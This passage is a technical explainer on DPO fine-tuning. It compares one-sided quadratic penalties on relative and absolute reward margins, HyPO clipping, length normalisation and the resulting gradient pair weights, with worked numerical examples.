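# Penalising confident mistakes in preference-based fine-tuning: one-sided and quadratic penalties on the reward margin

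## Preference pairs, DPO and what counts as a confident mistake

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers train the model on preference pairs to make answers of the favoured kind more likely. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The best-known method for training directly on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

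DPO minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a pair and low when it does well. One possible change to DPO is to add a penalty to that loss that is zero when the model ranks the pair correctly. When the model ranks the rejected answer higher, the penalty grows with the size of the error, often as its square.

The best-resourced laboratories no longer favour DPO, but it remains in use. In *Lecture 6*, Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on the field, lists several recent open models that relied on it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined it with a related method. Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

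The labels come from various sources. Rafailov and colleagues used, among other data, about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Today a strong language model often judges the responses instead. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took preferred answers from a large model and rejected answers from a small one of the same family, so "rejected" there indicates which model wrote the answer. The label doesn't guarantee that an answer is true in any of these cases.

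One example of a preference pair comes from Roitman (2026), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The prompt is a request to explain quantum entanglement to a ten-year-old. The preferred answer describes two magic coins where, if you flip one and get heads, the other instantly becomes tails, however far away it is. The rejected answer is a textbook definition, which says that two particles become correlated so that nobody can describe the state of one independently of the other.

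### The log-probability of an answer

DPO uses a policy, which is the model being trained, and a reference model, which stays frozen. The reference model is usually a copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the policy normally starts out identical to it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a stored answer, the training code feeds in the prompt and the answer and reads off the probability of each token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers. Since the product is tiny, the code works with natural logarithms and adds them up:

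$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. The sum runs over the answer's tokens only, with the prompt as context. Every term is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and an answer that scores one nat higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

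Roitman gives four log-probabilities for the entanglement pair, at a moment when training has already moved the policy a little.

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (magic coins) | −15.3 | −16.1 | +0.8 |
| Rejected (textbook definition) | −12.8 | −12.5 | −0.3 |

The policy has become somewhat more likely to produce the coins and somewhat less likely to produce the definition. It still gives the definition about twelve times the probability of the coins.

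### From rewards to the DPO loss

To turn such numbers into a loss, DPO borrows a statistical model of choice that dates from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

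The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probability, because only the difference between rewards matters.

Before DPO, the usual procedure had two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make the policy score well on it. A second term in the objective held the policy back, charging it for drifting away from the reference model at a rate set by a constant, beta ($\beta$). The starting point of DPO is that this objective has an exact solution. For any reward, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

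$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy. Write $s^*(y)$ for the answer's log-probability under the best policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Then

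$$r(x,y) = \beta \, s^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, which both answers in a pair share, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, which removes the need for a separate reward model.

What remains of the reward, with the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one, is the implicit reward: beta times the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. Write $s(y)$ for the log of that ratio, which is the number in the last column of the table above, so that the implicit reward is $\beta \, s(y)$. The relative margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer, $y_w$, minus that of the rejected answer, $y_l$:

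$$m = \beta \, s(y_w) - \beta \, s(y_l)$$

The DPO loss for a pair is then the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Training minimises the average of this over the dataset.

With beta at 0.1, the coins have an implicit reward of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the definition has 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03. The relative margin is 0.08 − (−0.03) = 0.11. The implied probability that a judge prefers the coins is σ(0.11), or 52.7%, and the loss is 0.64. At the start of training, the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, so every pair has a relative margin of zero, an implied probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. This pair has since moved slightly in the right direction.

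Beta converts nats into units of reward. At a beta of 0.1, ten nats equal one unit, so a relative margin of 3 requires the policy to shift the log-probability gap between the two answers by thirty nats from its value under the reference model. At 0.5, the same margin takes only six nats. A larger beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Roitman recommends 0.1 as a starting value and describes settings from 0.01 to 0.5.

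### Two margins

The literature uses "margin" loosely. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) defines it, for any scoring function, as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. In DPO the score is the implicit reward, and this difference is the relative margin. The alternative is the absolute margin, which leaves out the reference model and is the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

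For the entanglement pair, the relative margin is positive, but the absolute margin is −15.3 − (−12.8) = −2.5. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, rewrite the DPO loss to show that the relative margin is beta times the difference between the policy's absolute margin and the reference model's. The reference model's absolute margin was −3.6, so the relative margin is 0.1 × (−2.5 − (−3.6)) = 0.11, as before. It is positive because the policy has improved on the reference model, even though the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

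Ordinary monitoring also uses the relative margin. The sample DPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts a pair as correct whenever the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, so it would already count the entanglement pair as correct. Yang and colleagues show more generally that a policy can keep lowering its DPO loss while its absolute margin stays below zero. A phrase like "the model ranks the pair wrongly" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which margin is meant.

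### What counts as a confident mistake

A pair is misranked if its margin is below zero, whichever kind of margin is used. A confident mistake is a misranked pair whose margin is far below zero.

Suppose that later in training, perhaps as a side effect of updates on other pairs, the policy's log-probability for the coins falls to −46.1, thirty nats below its reference value, while the definition is at its reference value of −12.5. The relative margin is now −3, the implied probability that a judge prefers the coins is 4.7%, and the DPO loss is 3.05. A pair with a margin of −0.1 has an implied probability of 47.5% and a loss of 0.74. Both pairs are misranked, but at −0.1 the policy is close to indifferent and a few more updates might well reverse the order, whereas at −3 its implicit reward implies odds of about twenty to one in favour of the wrong answer.

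No natural threshold separates the two cases, and it is easy to misjudge a margin because relative and absolute margins use different scales. A relative margin of −3 with beta at 0.1 means the policy has moved thirty nats in the wrong direction, whereas an absolute margin of −3 means only that the policy gives the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the preferred one. That can easily happen when the preferred answer is a little longer.

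A confident mistake, in the sense used here, is a wrong ordering of two answers already in a dataset. This differs from the common complaint that language models state falsehoods with confidence, which concerns what a model writes when a user asks it a question. Penalising confident mistakes might also help with that problem. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a misconception that half the population holds. They say a model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

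The entanglement pair shows how much a confident mistake on a preference pair can differ from a factual error. The rejected answer is the more accurate one, while the magic coins in the chosen answer are a simplification that a physicist would want to correct. A policy with a relative margin of −3 on this pair has made a confident mistake by favouring a true statement that would confuse a ten-year-old. Conversely, a policy could rank every stored pair correctly and still invent a date when asked a question unlike any of them.

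### The penalty in its simplest form

The simplest version of the idea adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) + \lambda \, \max(0, -m)^2$$

The maximum makes the added term zero when $m$ is zero or positive, which leaves the plain DPO loss. When $m$ is negative, the term is $\lambda m^2$, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is a strength that the developer chooses. The absolute margin can also replace $m$ inside the maximum.

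With lambda at 1, the penalty adds only 0.01 to the loss for the pair at −0.1. For the pair at −3, it adds 9 to a DPO loss of 3.05. The loss for the confident mistake is about four times the loss for the near-tie under plain DPO, and about sixteen times with the penalty. For large errors, the DPO loss rises roughly in proportion to the size of the error. The squared penalty rises faster, so it also changes how strongly such pairs affect the update.

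A near-tie gives a developer little information, and treating it as a serious failure would mostly amplify noise. A pair with a margin of thirty nats in the wrong direction looks more like a preference the policy has learned backwards. If errors of that kind do more damage once the model is in use, which is a plausible guess, it makes sense to focus more of the training on them.

The guess can fail, though, as a deliberately extreme example in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) shows. In this field, candidate solutions carry numerical rewards. In one pair, the policy favours the better solution by only 0.01 nats, although that solution is worth 10 units more. In the other, the policy favours the worse solution by 50 nats, but the better one is worth only 0.01 units more. The paper uses no reference model and multiplies log-probabilities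 by 0.05, so the implied probabilities of the correct order are about 50% and 8%. A logistic loss like DPO's already pushes harder on the second pair, even though its order matters much less. A squared penalty on the same scaled margin would add 6.25 times lambda to that pair's loss and nothing to the first's. The margin measures how firmly the policy has the order backwards, but a bare preference label doesn't indicate how much the order matters.

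No published trial appears to have tested this formula by itself. Two of its closest relatives share the abbreviation DPOP. One is DPO-Positive, proposed by Pal and colleagues in 2024. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), its penalty applies when the implicit reward of the preferred answer falls below zero, regardless of the rejected answer's reward. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the penalty as a constant, between 5 and 500 in the original work, times the number of nats by which the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen below its reference value.

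The other is DPO with Penalization, from Sun's *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). It applies a penalty only when the absolute margin is negative, but it penalises a third answer, which the reference model generates by taking the most probable token at every step. Sun tried several ways to set the strength of that penalty, including a squared margin. The square therefore affects how hard training pushes down the third answer, and is not a penalty on the pair's own margin. Sun's earlier course report, *DPPO*, introduces another near-identical abbreviation.

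These penalties give different results on the entanglement pair as Roitman gives it. The log-probability of the preferred answer, the one about coins, is 0.8 nats higher than under the reference model, so DPO-Positive adds nothing. The relative margin is +0.11, so the squared penalty on $m$ adds nothing either. The absolute margin is −2.5, so Sun's gate is open, and a squared penalty on the absolute margin would add $6.25\lambda$.

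## Choosing which margin to penalise

The entanglement pair has a relative margin of +0.11 and an absolute margin of −2.5. A rule that penalises the policy whenever "the rejected answer outranks the preferred one" therefore skips this pair if it uses the relative margin but penalises it if it uses the absolute margin. The pair is pessimistic because the reference model also gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

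Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's absolute margin and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The relative margin is then

$$m = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

A penalty on the relative margin applies when $\Delta_\theta$ is below $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, and a penalty on the absolute margin applies when $\Delta_\theta$ is below zero. Four cases can arise, shown in the table with $\beta = 0.1$. The first row is the entanglement pair, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

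| Case | $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ | $\Delta_\theta$ | Relative margin | Relative penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start, improving | −3.6 | −2.5 | +0.11 | off | on |
| Right at the start, slipping | +8 | +2 | −0.6 | on | off |
| Wrong at the start, getting worse | −3 | −10 | −0.7 | on | on |
| Wrong at the start, now right | −3 | +2 | +0.5 | off | off |

### What each penalty does at the first step

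Every relative margin is zero at the start of training. DPO still updates on every pair at that point, each with a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. A quadratic penalty on the relative margin has no effect yet, because its value and slope are both zero when the margin is zero. It begins to act only when a pair's margin falls below zero, for instance because an update on one prompt made the preferred answer to another less likely. It therefore protects only against errors that training introduces, not those the policy inherited.

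Kyunghyun Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO* makes nearly the same point after replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, $\max(0, -m)$, which is the relative penalty without the square. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, this loss is already zero on every pair, so the policy learns almost nothing. Cho says the same of ordinary DPO, which is incorrect because each pair's gradient starts with a weight of one half, but the point does hold for the relative penalty.

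A penalty on the absolute margin acts immediately on every pessimistic pair. For the entanglement pair, it starts at 3.6² = 12.96 times lambda, next to a DPO loss of 0.69. Much of that size comes from the units, and multiplying the absolute margin by beta before squaring reduces the penalty to 0.13 times lambda. Without this scaling, a lambda that suits one margin will be wrong for the other by a factor of 100 when beta is 0.1. The inherited errors can also be much larger than 3.6 nats. Yang and colleagues found that the reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a common preference dataset had a standard deviation of about 47 nats. For a pair with a margin of −47, the penalty would be about 2,200 times lambda before scaling and 22 times lambda after.

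### Misranked pairs that DPO leaves uncorrected

The absolute penalty is useful only if DPO does not already fix inherited errors. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) gave the first systematic evidence that it mostly doesn't. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, without using a reference model. Most of the tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. These models are now old, and the test was stricter on the UltraFeedback dataset, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order.

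In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run, which they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily. Yet at the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model began to overfit, DPO had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs. Most of the progress came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

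Their theorem on why this happens needs only a little algebra. Let $c = -\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected answer. The relative margin is then $\beta(\Delta_\theta + c)$. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta$ is at least zero, which is the same as saying that the relative margin is at least $\beta c$. Since the DPO loss falls as the relative margin rises, the ranking is correct exactly when

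$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With beta at 0.1, the entanglement pair's loss has to fall only to 0.53 before its order flips. If the reference model has a pair wrong by 30 nats, the loss has to fall to 0.049, and if it is wrong by 100 nats, to 0.00005. Chen and colleagues call the errors that cause trouble "mild". A 30-nat error can fit that description, because it amounts to a tenth of a nat per token across a 300-token answer, and many pairs have gaps of that size.

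### Premature satisfaction

DPO gives a pair less weight as its relative margin grows, since the weight is $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))$. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the effect on pessimistic pairs "premature satisfaction". In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy has improved by two nats, so the weight has dropped from 0.5 to $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, even though the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

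The example uses a beta of 1, which makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary practice. At a beta of 0.1, the same two nats leave the weight at 0.45. The effect becomes serious when the gap inherited from the reference model is wide. With a beta of 0.1, a reference margin of −50 and a policy margin of −10, the weight is 0.018, even though the ranking is still wrong by ten nats.

Pessimistic pairs are also common. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins over the training split of UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs, for three models based on Llama-3-8B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had already been preference-trained. Stronger reference models gave fewer pessimistic pairs, but even under the strongest, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic.

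Yang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the language of ranking losses. A hinge loss for ranking asks the better item to lead by some target amount and is zero once it does. They prove that the DPO loss, divided by beta, approaches such a hinge loss as beta grows:

$$\lim_{\beta \to \infty} \frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)$$

The target is the reference margin, which is negative on a pessimistic pair. For the entanglement pair, the policy meets its target as soon as it favours the wrong answer by less than 3.6 nats. At realistic values of beta, the push to raise the margin never stops entirely, but it weakens between the reference margin and zero, a region Yang and colleagues call the undesirable solution space.

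To test whether pairs collect in the undesirable region, they deliberately made the reference model worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained the resulting model on the remaining pairs with their original labels. The share of pessimistic pairs rose to between 53% and 60%. No pair was in the undesirable region at the first step, because the policy and reference margins were equal. The share of pairs in that region then climbed as margins improved without crossing zero. Under DPO, many margins stalled just below zero.

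### Replacing a negative target by zero

A developer can raise the target without adding a penalty. The remedy of Yuan and colleagues, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, keeps the logistic loss and changes one quantity inside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

This is ordinary DPO when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. When it doesn't, zero replaces the negative reference margin, so the loss depends only on the absolute margin. In the paper's example, the weight rises from 0.12 to $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. On the entanglement pair, with a beta of 0.1, it rises from 0.47 to 0.56.

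HyPO, like a penalty on the absolute margin, acts on pessimistic pairs from the first step. It does not need the penalty's lambda, and its pair weight cannot exceed one, whereas the gradient of a squared penalty keeps growing with the error. HyPO also keeps increasing the margin after the pair is ranked correctly, as DPO does, while the penalty has no effect once the absolute margin reaches zero.

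The cleanest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with the simplest version of HyPO, using the same starting checkpoint and settings. Training took about as long with either method. The policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly by absolute margin after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges pairs of answers, the HyPO model beat the DPO model 55.9% of the time. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for the DPO model.

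Beta was only 0.01 in that comparison. At that value, the pair with margins of −50 and −10 would get a weight of 0.52 under HyPO and 0.40 under DPO, so a fairly modest change in weight seems to have been enough to produce the gain. Roughly four in ten held-out pairs were still misranked.

The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from combining clipping with two other changes. The reference model has already gone through preference training, and the policy must beat the clipped reference margin by a further ten nats. On Llama-3-8B, this combination reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, which is 10.4 points above DPO, and clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of those points. The average across six general tests held up, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were lower than with DPO in three of four settings, by up to five points.

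Yang and colleagues report a less favourable result for clipping. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts an extra amount from the relative margin, and subtracts more when both answers are improbable under the reference model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.0%, compared with 23.9% for a version of DPO with a clipped reference. The comparison doesn't include plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether clipping helped or hurt relative to DPO. CPO's formula also adds the inverse probabilities of the two answers. That sum is already about ten million for the very short entanglement pair, so a working version must rescale it somehow.

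### The case for keeping the reference model

It is tempting to treat every pair that stays misranked as a failure of DPO. But the objective from which DPO derives, that of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), deliberately charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. Its ideal policy has an absolute margin of

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

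If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly by more than the second term can offset, the ideal policy also gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as the optimal trade-off for RLHF. A penalty on the absolute margin therefore departs from the original objective by prioritising correct order over staying close to the reference model, at least on the pairs in the dataset.

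It is unclear how often the two aims conflict. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition for $\Delta^*$ to be positive, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. Chen and colleagues used an equivalent formula with the proportion of human raters who preferred each answer, and estimated that a perfectly trained model would rank more than 90% of pairs correctly in most cases. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size assigned to the reward difference. In Yang's measurement the second term averaged only 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, judges would then split 50.5% to 49.5%, which is implausibly close for pairs with a clear label. Chen and colleagues instead treated a unanimous vote as near-certainty, which can make the second term very large. The true rate of conflict is probably between the two estimates.

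Yang and colleagues also prove a stronger claim, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the condition holds on every pair. For the "only if" part, they argue that DPO can always lower its loss by pushing the margin above the RLHF optimum. With one fixed label per pair, though, this is also true of pairs that satisfy the condition. The loss does have a negative target, but the sharp distinction between equivalent and non-equivalent cases is less convincing.

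Staying near the reference model also has a practical benefit, because most of a model's ability to write well comes from earlier training. A policy can learn to rank the answers in a preference dataset even as its own answers get worse. When they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's newly generated answers. Both rose at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept improving.

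They then multiplied the reference margin inside the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 gives a loss on the absolute margin, and 1 gives ordinary DPO, which uses the relative margin. Ranking accuracy and win rate were more closely correlated when the factor was larger. Cho proposes the same adjustable factor, arguing that two reference models with the same rankings but different levels of confidence shouldn't lead to very different policies. A developer can therefore gate the penalty on a margin between the absolute and relative ones by choosing a factor between 0 and 1.

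Adding a penalty on the absolute margin has an advantage over dropping the reference model, because the DPO term stays in the loss and the penalty vanishes once the absolute margin reaches zero. This doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference, since DPO's push on the margin weakens as the margin grows but never reverses. If a pair starts at an absolute margin of −47 nats, a strong penalty keeps raising the margin until it reaches zero. At a beta of 0.1, that 47-nat change gives a relative margin of 4.7 and an implied confidence of 99% in the label. If the label is wrong, the penalty trains the policy to reproduce the error, a risk that Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge for HyPO.

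### Length and the gate

Long answers have low summed log-probabilities, whatever their quality. Preferred answers tend to be longer, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a gate on the summed absolute margin will count many of them as misranked. On a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction data, the four tuned models in their study ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-probability, which is worse than guessing. Averaging over tokens instead raised this to 53% or 54%, and so would have closed the gate on more than a tenth of the pairs. Yuan and colleagues also used sums when they classed 45% of pairs as pessimistic, so some of those pairs probably just have a long preferred answer.

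Length affects the relative margin less, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the decrease that comes from a response being longer. Changes in log-probability relative to the reference model still add up over tokens. *SteadyThought* (2026) attributes DPO's sensitivity to length differences to this accumulation, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, makes the same argument for using averages instead of sums.

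Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. The reference model gives them average log-probabilities of −1.00 and −1.20 per token. Training lowers the policy's log-probability for both answers by 0.05 nats per token, so the per-token gap between them stays the same. The four possible margins, before multiplying by beta, are as follows.

| Margin | Calculation | Value | Penalty | Where it appears |
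|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed relative | −15 − (−10) | −5 | on | DPO |
| Mean relative | −0.05 − (−0.05) | 0 | off | length-normalised DPO |
| Summed absolute | −315 − (−250) | −65 | on | Sun's gate; HyPO on pessimistic pairs |
| Mean absolute | −1.05 − (−1.25) | +0.20 | off | SimPO |

SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) uses average log-probabilities with no reference model and sets a fixed margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Sun's best-performing variant normalises the penalty on the third answer by length, but the gate that controls the penalty compares summed log-probabilities, so it will tend to open on pairs with a long preferred answer. The opposite error occurs when the rejected answer is long, because its low sum can hide a ranking that is wrong per token.

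Averaged margins need different settings from summed ones. *Limite 1B* uses a beta of 5 with the mean relative margin, which for a 250-token answer is equivalent to 0.02 per nat of summed log-probability, within the usual range for DPO. A lambda chosen for summed margins will also be on the wrong scale for averaged ones, and squaring the margin makes the mismatch larger.

The evidence that averaging improves the trained model is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes length-normalised DPO as more stable, less sensitive to settings and less wordy. Yuan and colleagues left normalisation out of HyPO because they considered it too sensitive to settings. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), length-normalised DPO without further regularisation scored slightly below ordinary DPO on the first version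 of AlpacaEval with all three models tested (93.0% against 94.7% with Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example). That benchmark doesn't correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, so it may undervalue a method that shortens them. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that normalisation clearly hurt its own variant of DPO on two benchmarks, and notes that dividing by length also lowers the effective beta.

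Theory doesn't settle how to correct for length either. *DPO Unchained* (2025) derives division by length from one standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, but a different measure leads to adding a positive amount for every token. Chen and colleagues raise a more basic concern, that a correct length-normalised ranking may be a poor guide to what the model will write, because the model generates text from its ordinary probabilities and nobody knows how to sample from the normalised ones.

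These results mostly come from trials that changed the whole loss. Because a penalty is a separate term, a developer can keep DPO's summed margin and use per-token averages only in the gate and the penalty. None of these trials tested that combination, but it avoids most of the false alarms caused by length without changing how DPO treats the other pairs.

### What speaks for each choice

The relative margin suits a developer who trusts the reference model and worries about what training might break. It is consistent with the derivation of DPO, standard training code already records it, and the penalty stays at zero unless training makes the model worse on a pair than it was at the start. The penalty will do very little to stop the finished model from favouring answers people rejected, because it is zero for any error inherited from the reference model that training has reduced even slightly.

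For that complaint, the absolute margin is the better one to penalise, preferably averaged over tokens and with a small lambda at first. This moves the trained model further from the reference model, mainly on pairs where the label and the reference model disagree. HyPO is a more cautious way to pursue the same goal. It has been tested in a controlled trial, limits the influence of any one pair and has no penalty strength to tune. However, it uses summed log-probabilities, so the length problem remains.

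Before any training, it helps to count the pairs on which an absolute gate would open at the first step, once with summed log-probabilities and once with per-token averages. This requires only the reference model's log-probabilities. If the count drops sharply with averages, the summed gate is responding largely to length. If it stays high, the reference model's ranking really does conflict with the labels, and it is worth reading some of those pairs before deciding whether to trust the model or the labels.

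## The penalty's shape and what it does to the gradient

The gate determines which pairs a penalty acts on, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly it acts. At each step, the training code computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Adding 100 to every pair's loss would not change this update, but making the loss steeper for one kind of pair would give those pairs more influence on it.

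### Deriving the pair weight

The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the relative margin, so its gradient has two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}\, \nabla_\theta m$$

The first factor needs two facts about the sigmoid, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also uses in its derivation. Its derivative is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ equals $\sigma(-m)$. Therefore

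$$\frac{d}{dm}\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big) = -\frac{\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The minus sign means that raising the margin lowers the loss. The size of the slope, $w(m) = \sigma(-m)$, is the pair weight.

In the second factor, the reference model's log-probabilities are constants and drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

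A training step therefore pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, in proportion to $\beta\, w(m)$. DPO already gives misranked pairs more weight than correctly ranked ones. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a version that weighted every pair equally could make the language model degenerate.

The weight has a ceiling, though. However wrong the model is, $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1. The quadratic penalty, $\lambda\max(0,-m)^2$, removes the ceiling. Its slope has size $2\lambda|m|$ when the margin is negative and zero otherwise, so the total becomes

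$$w(m) = \sigma(-m) + 2\lambda \max(0,-m)$$

A linear penalty, $\lambda\max(0,-m)$, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the weight of every misranked pair. The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$ for both penalties and $\beta = 0.1$ to convert margins to nats.

| Relative margin | Shift from the reference model | DPO | DPO + linear | DPO + quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 20 nats, right direction | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
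| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 10 nats, wrong direction | 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| −3 | 30 nats, wrong direction | 0.95 | 1.45 | 3.95 |
| −6 | 60 nats, wrong direction | 1.00 | 1.50 | 7.00 |

Under DPO, the gradient is barely larger for a pair with a reward margin of −6 than for one at −3. The linear penalty increases both gradients by the same amount. The quadratic penalty adds an amount that grows by $2\lambda$ with each further unit of error.

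Suppose a batch contains four pairs, with margins of +1, 0, −1 and −6. Under DPO their weights add up to 2.5, and the worst pair has 40% of the total. The linear penalty raises that share to only 43%. The quadratic penalty raises it to 74%, cuts the share of the pair at +1 from 11% to 3%, and increases the total weight to 9.5. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient by its recent size, so the total tends to matter less than the shares. The three milder pairs may therefore contribute less to the update than they would under plain DPO.

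The same calculation works for a penalty on the absolute margin, because $\beta\Delta_\theta$ and $m$ differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient. For the entanglement pair, whose DPO weight is 0.47, the penalty adds 0.25 if the margin is first multiplied by $\beta$ and 25 if it is not.

### Equal weights, unequal updates

Two pairs with the same weight can still change the model by very different amounts. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step on one pair alone, with learning rate $\eta$, changes that pair's margin by about

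$$\eta\, \beta^2\, w(m)\, \lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$$

If the two answers solve the same arithmetic problem and differ only in the last line, their gradients are similar and mostly cancel, so the margin moves slowly even at a high weight. The difference between the gradients is larger when the answers have little in common, and also when they are long, because the gradients add up over more tokens.

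*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence between the two answers gradient entanglement and derives it for a general class of losses that includes DPO and SimPO. In SimPO, the difference also comes from the formula, which divides each answer's gradient by its number of tokens. At any given weight, the shorter answer in a pair therefore gets a larger gradient per token.

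The 74% in the batch example is therefore the worst pair's share of the weight, and that pair's share of the actual update could be well above or below 74%. Pair weights describe the effect of changing the loss when everything else about the pairs stays the same.

### A family of loss shapes

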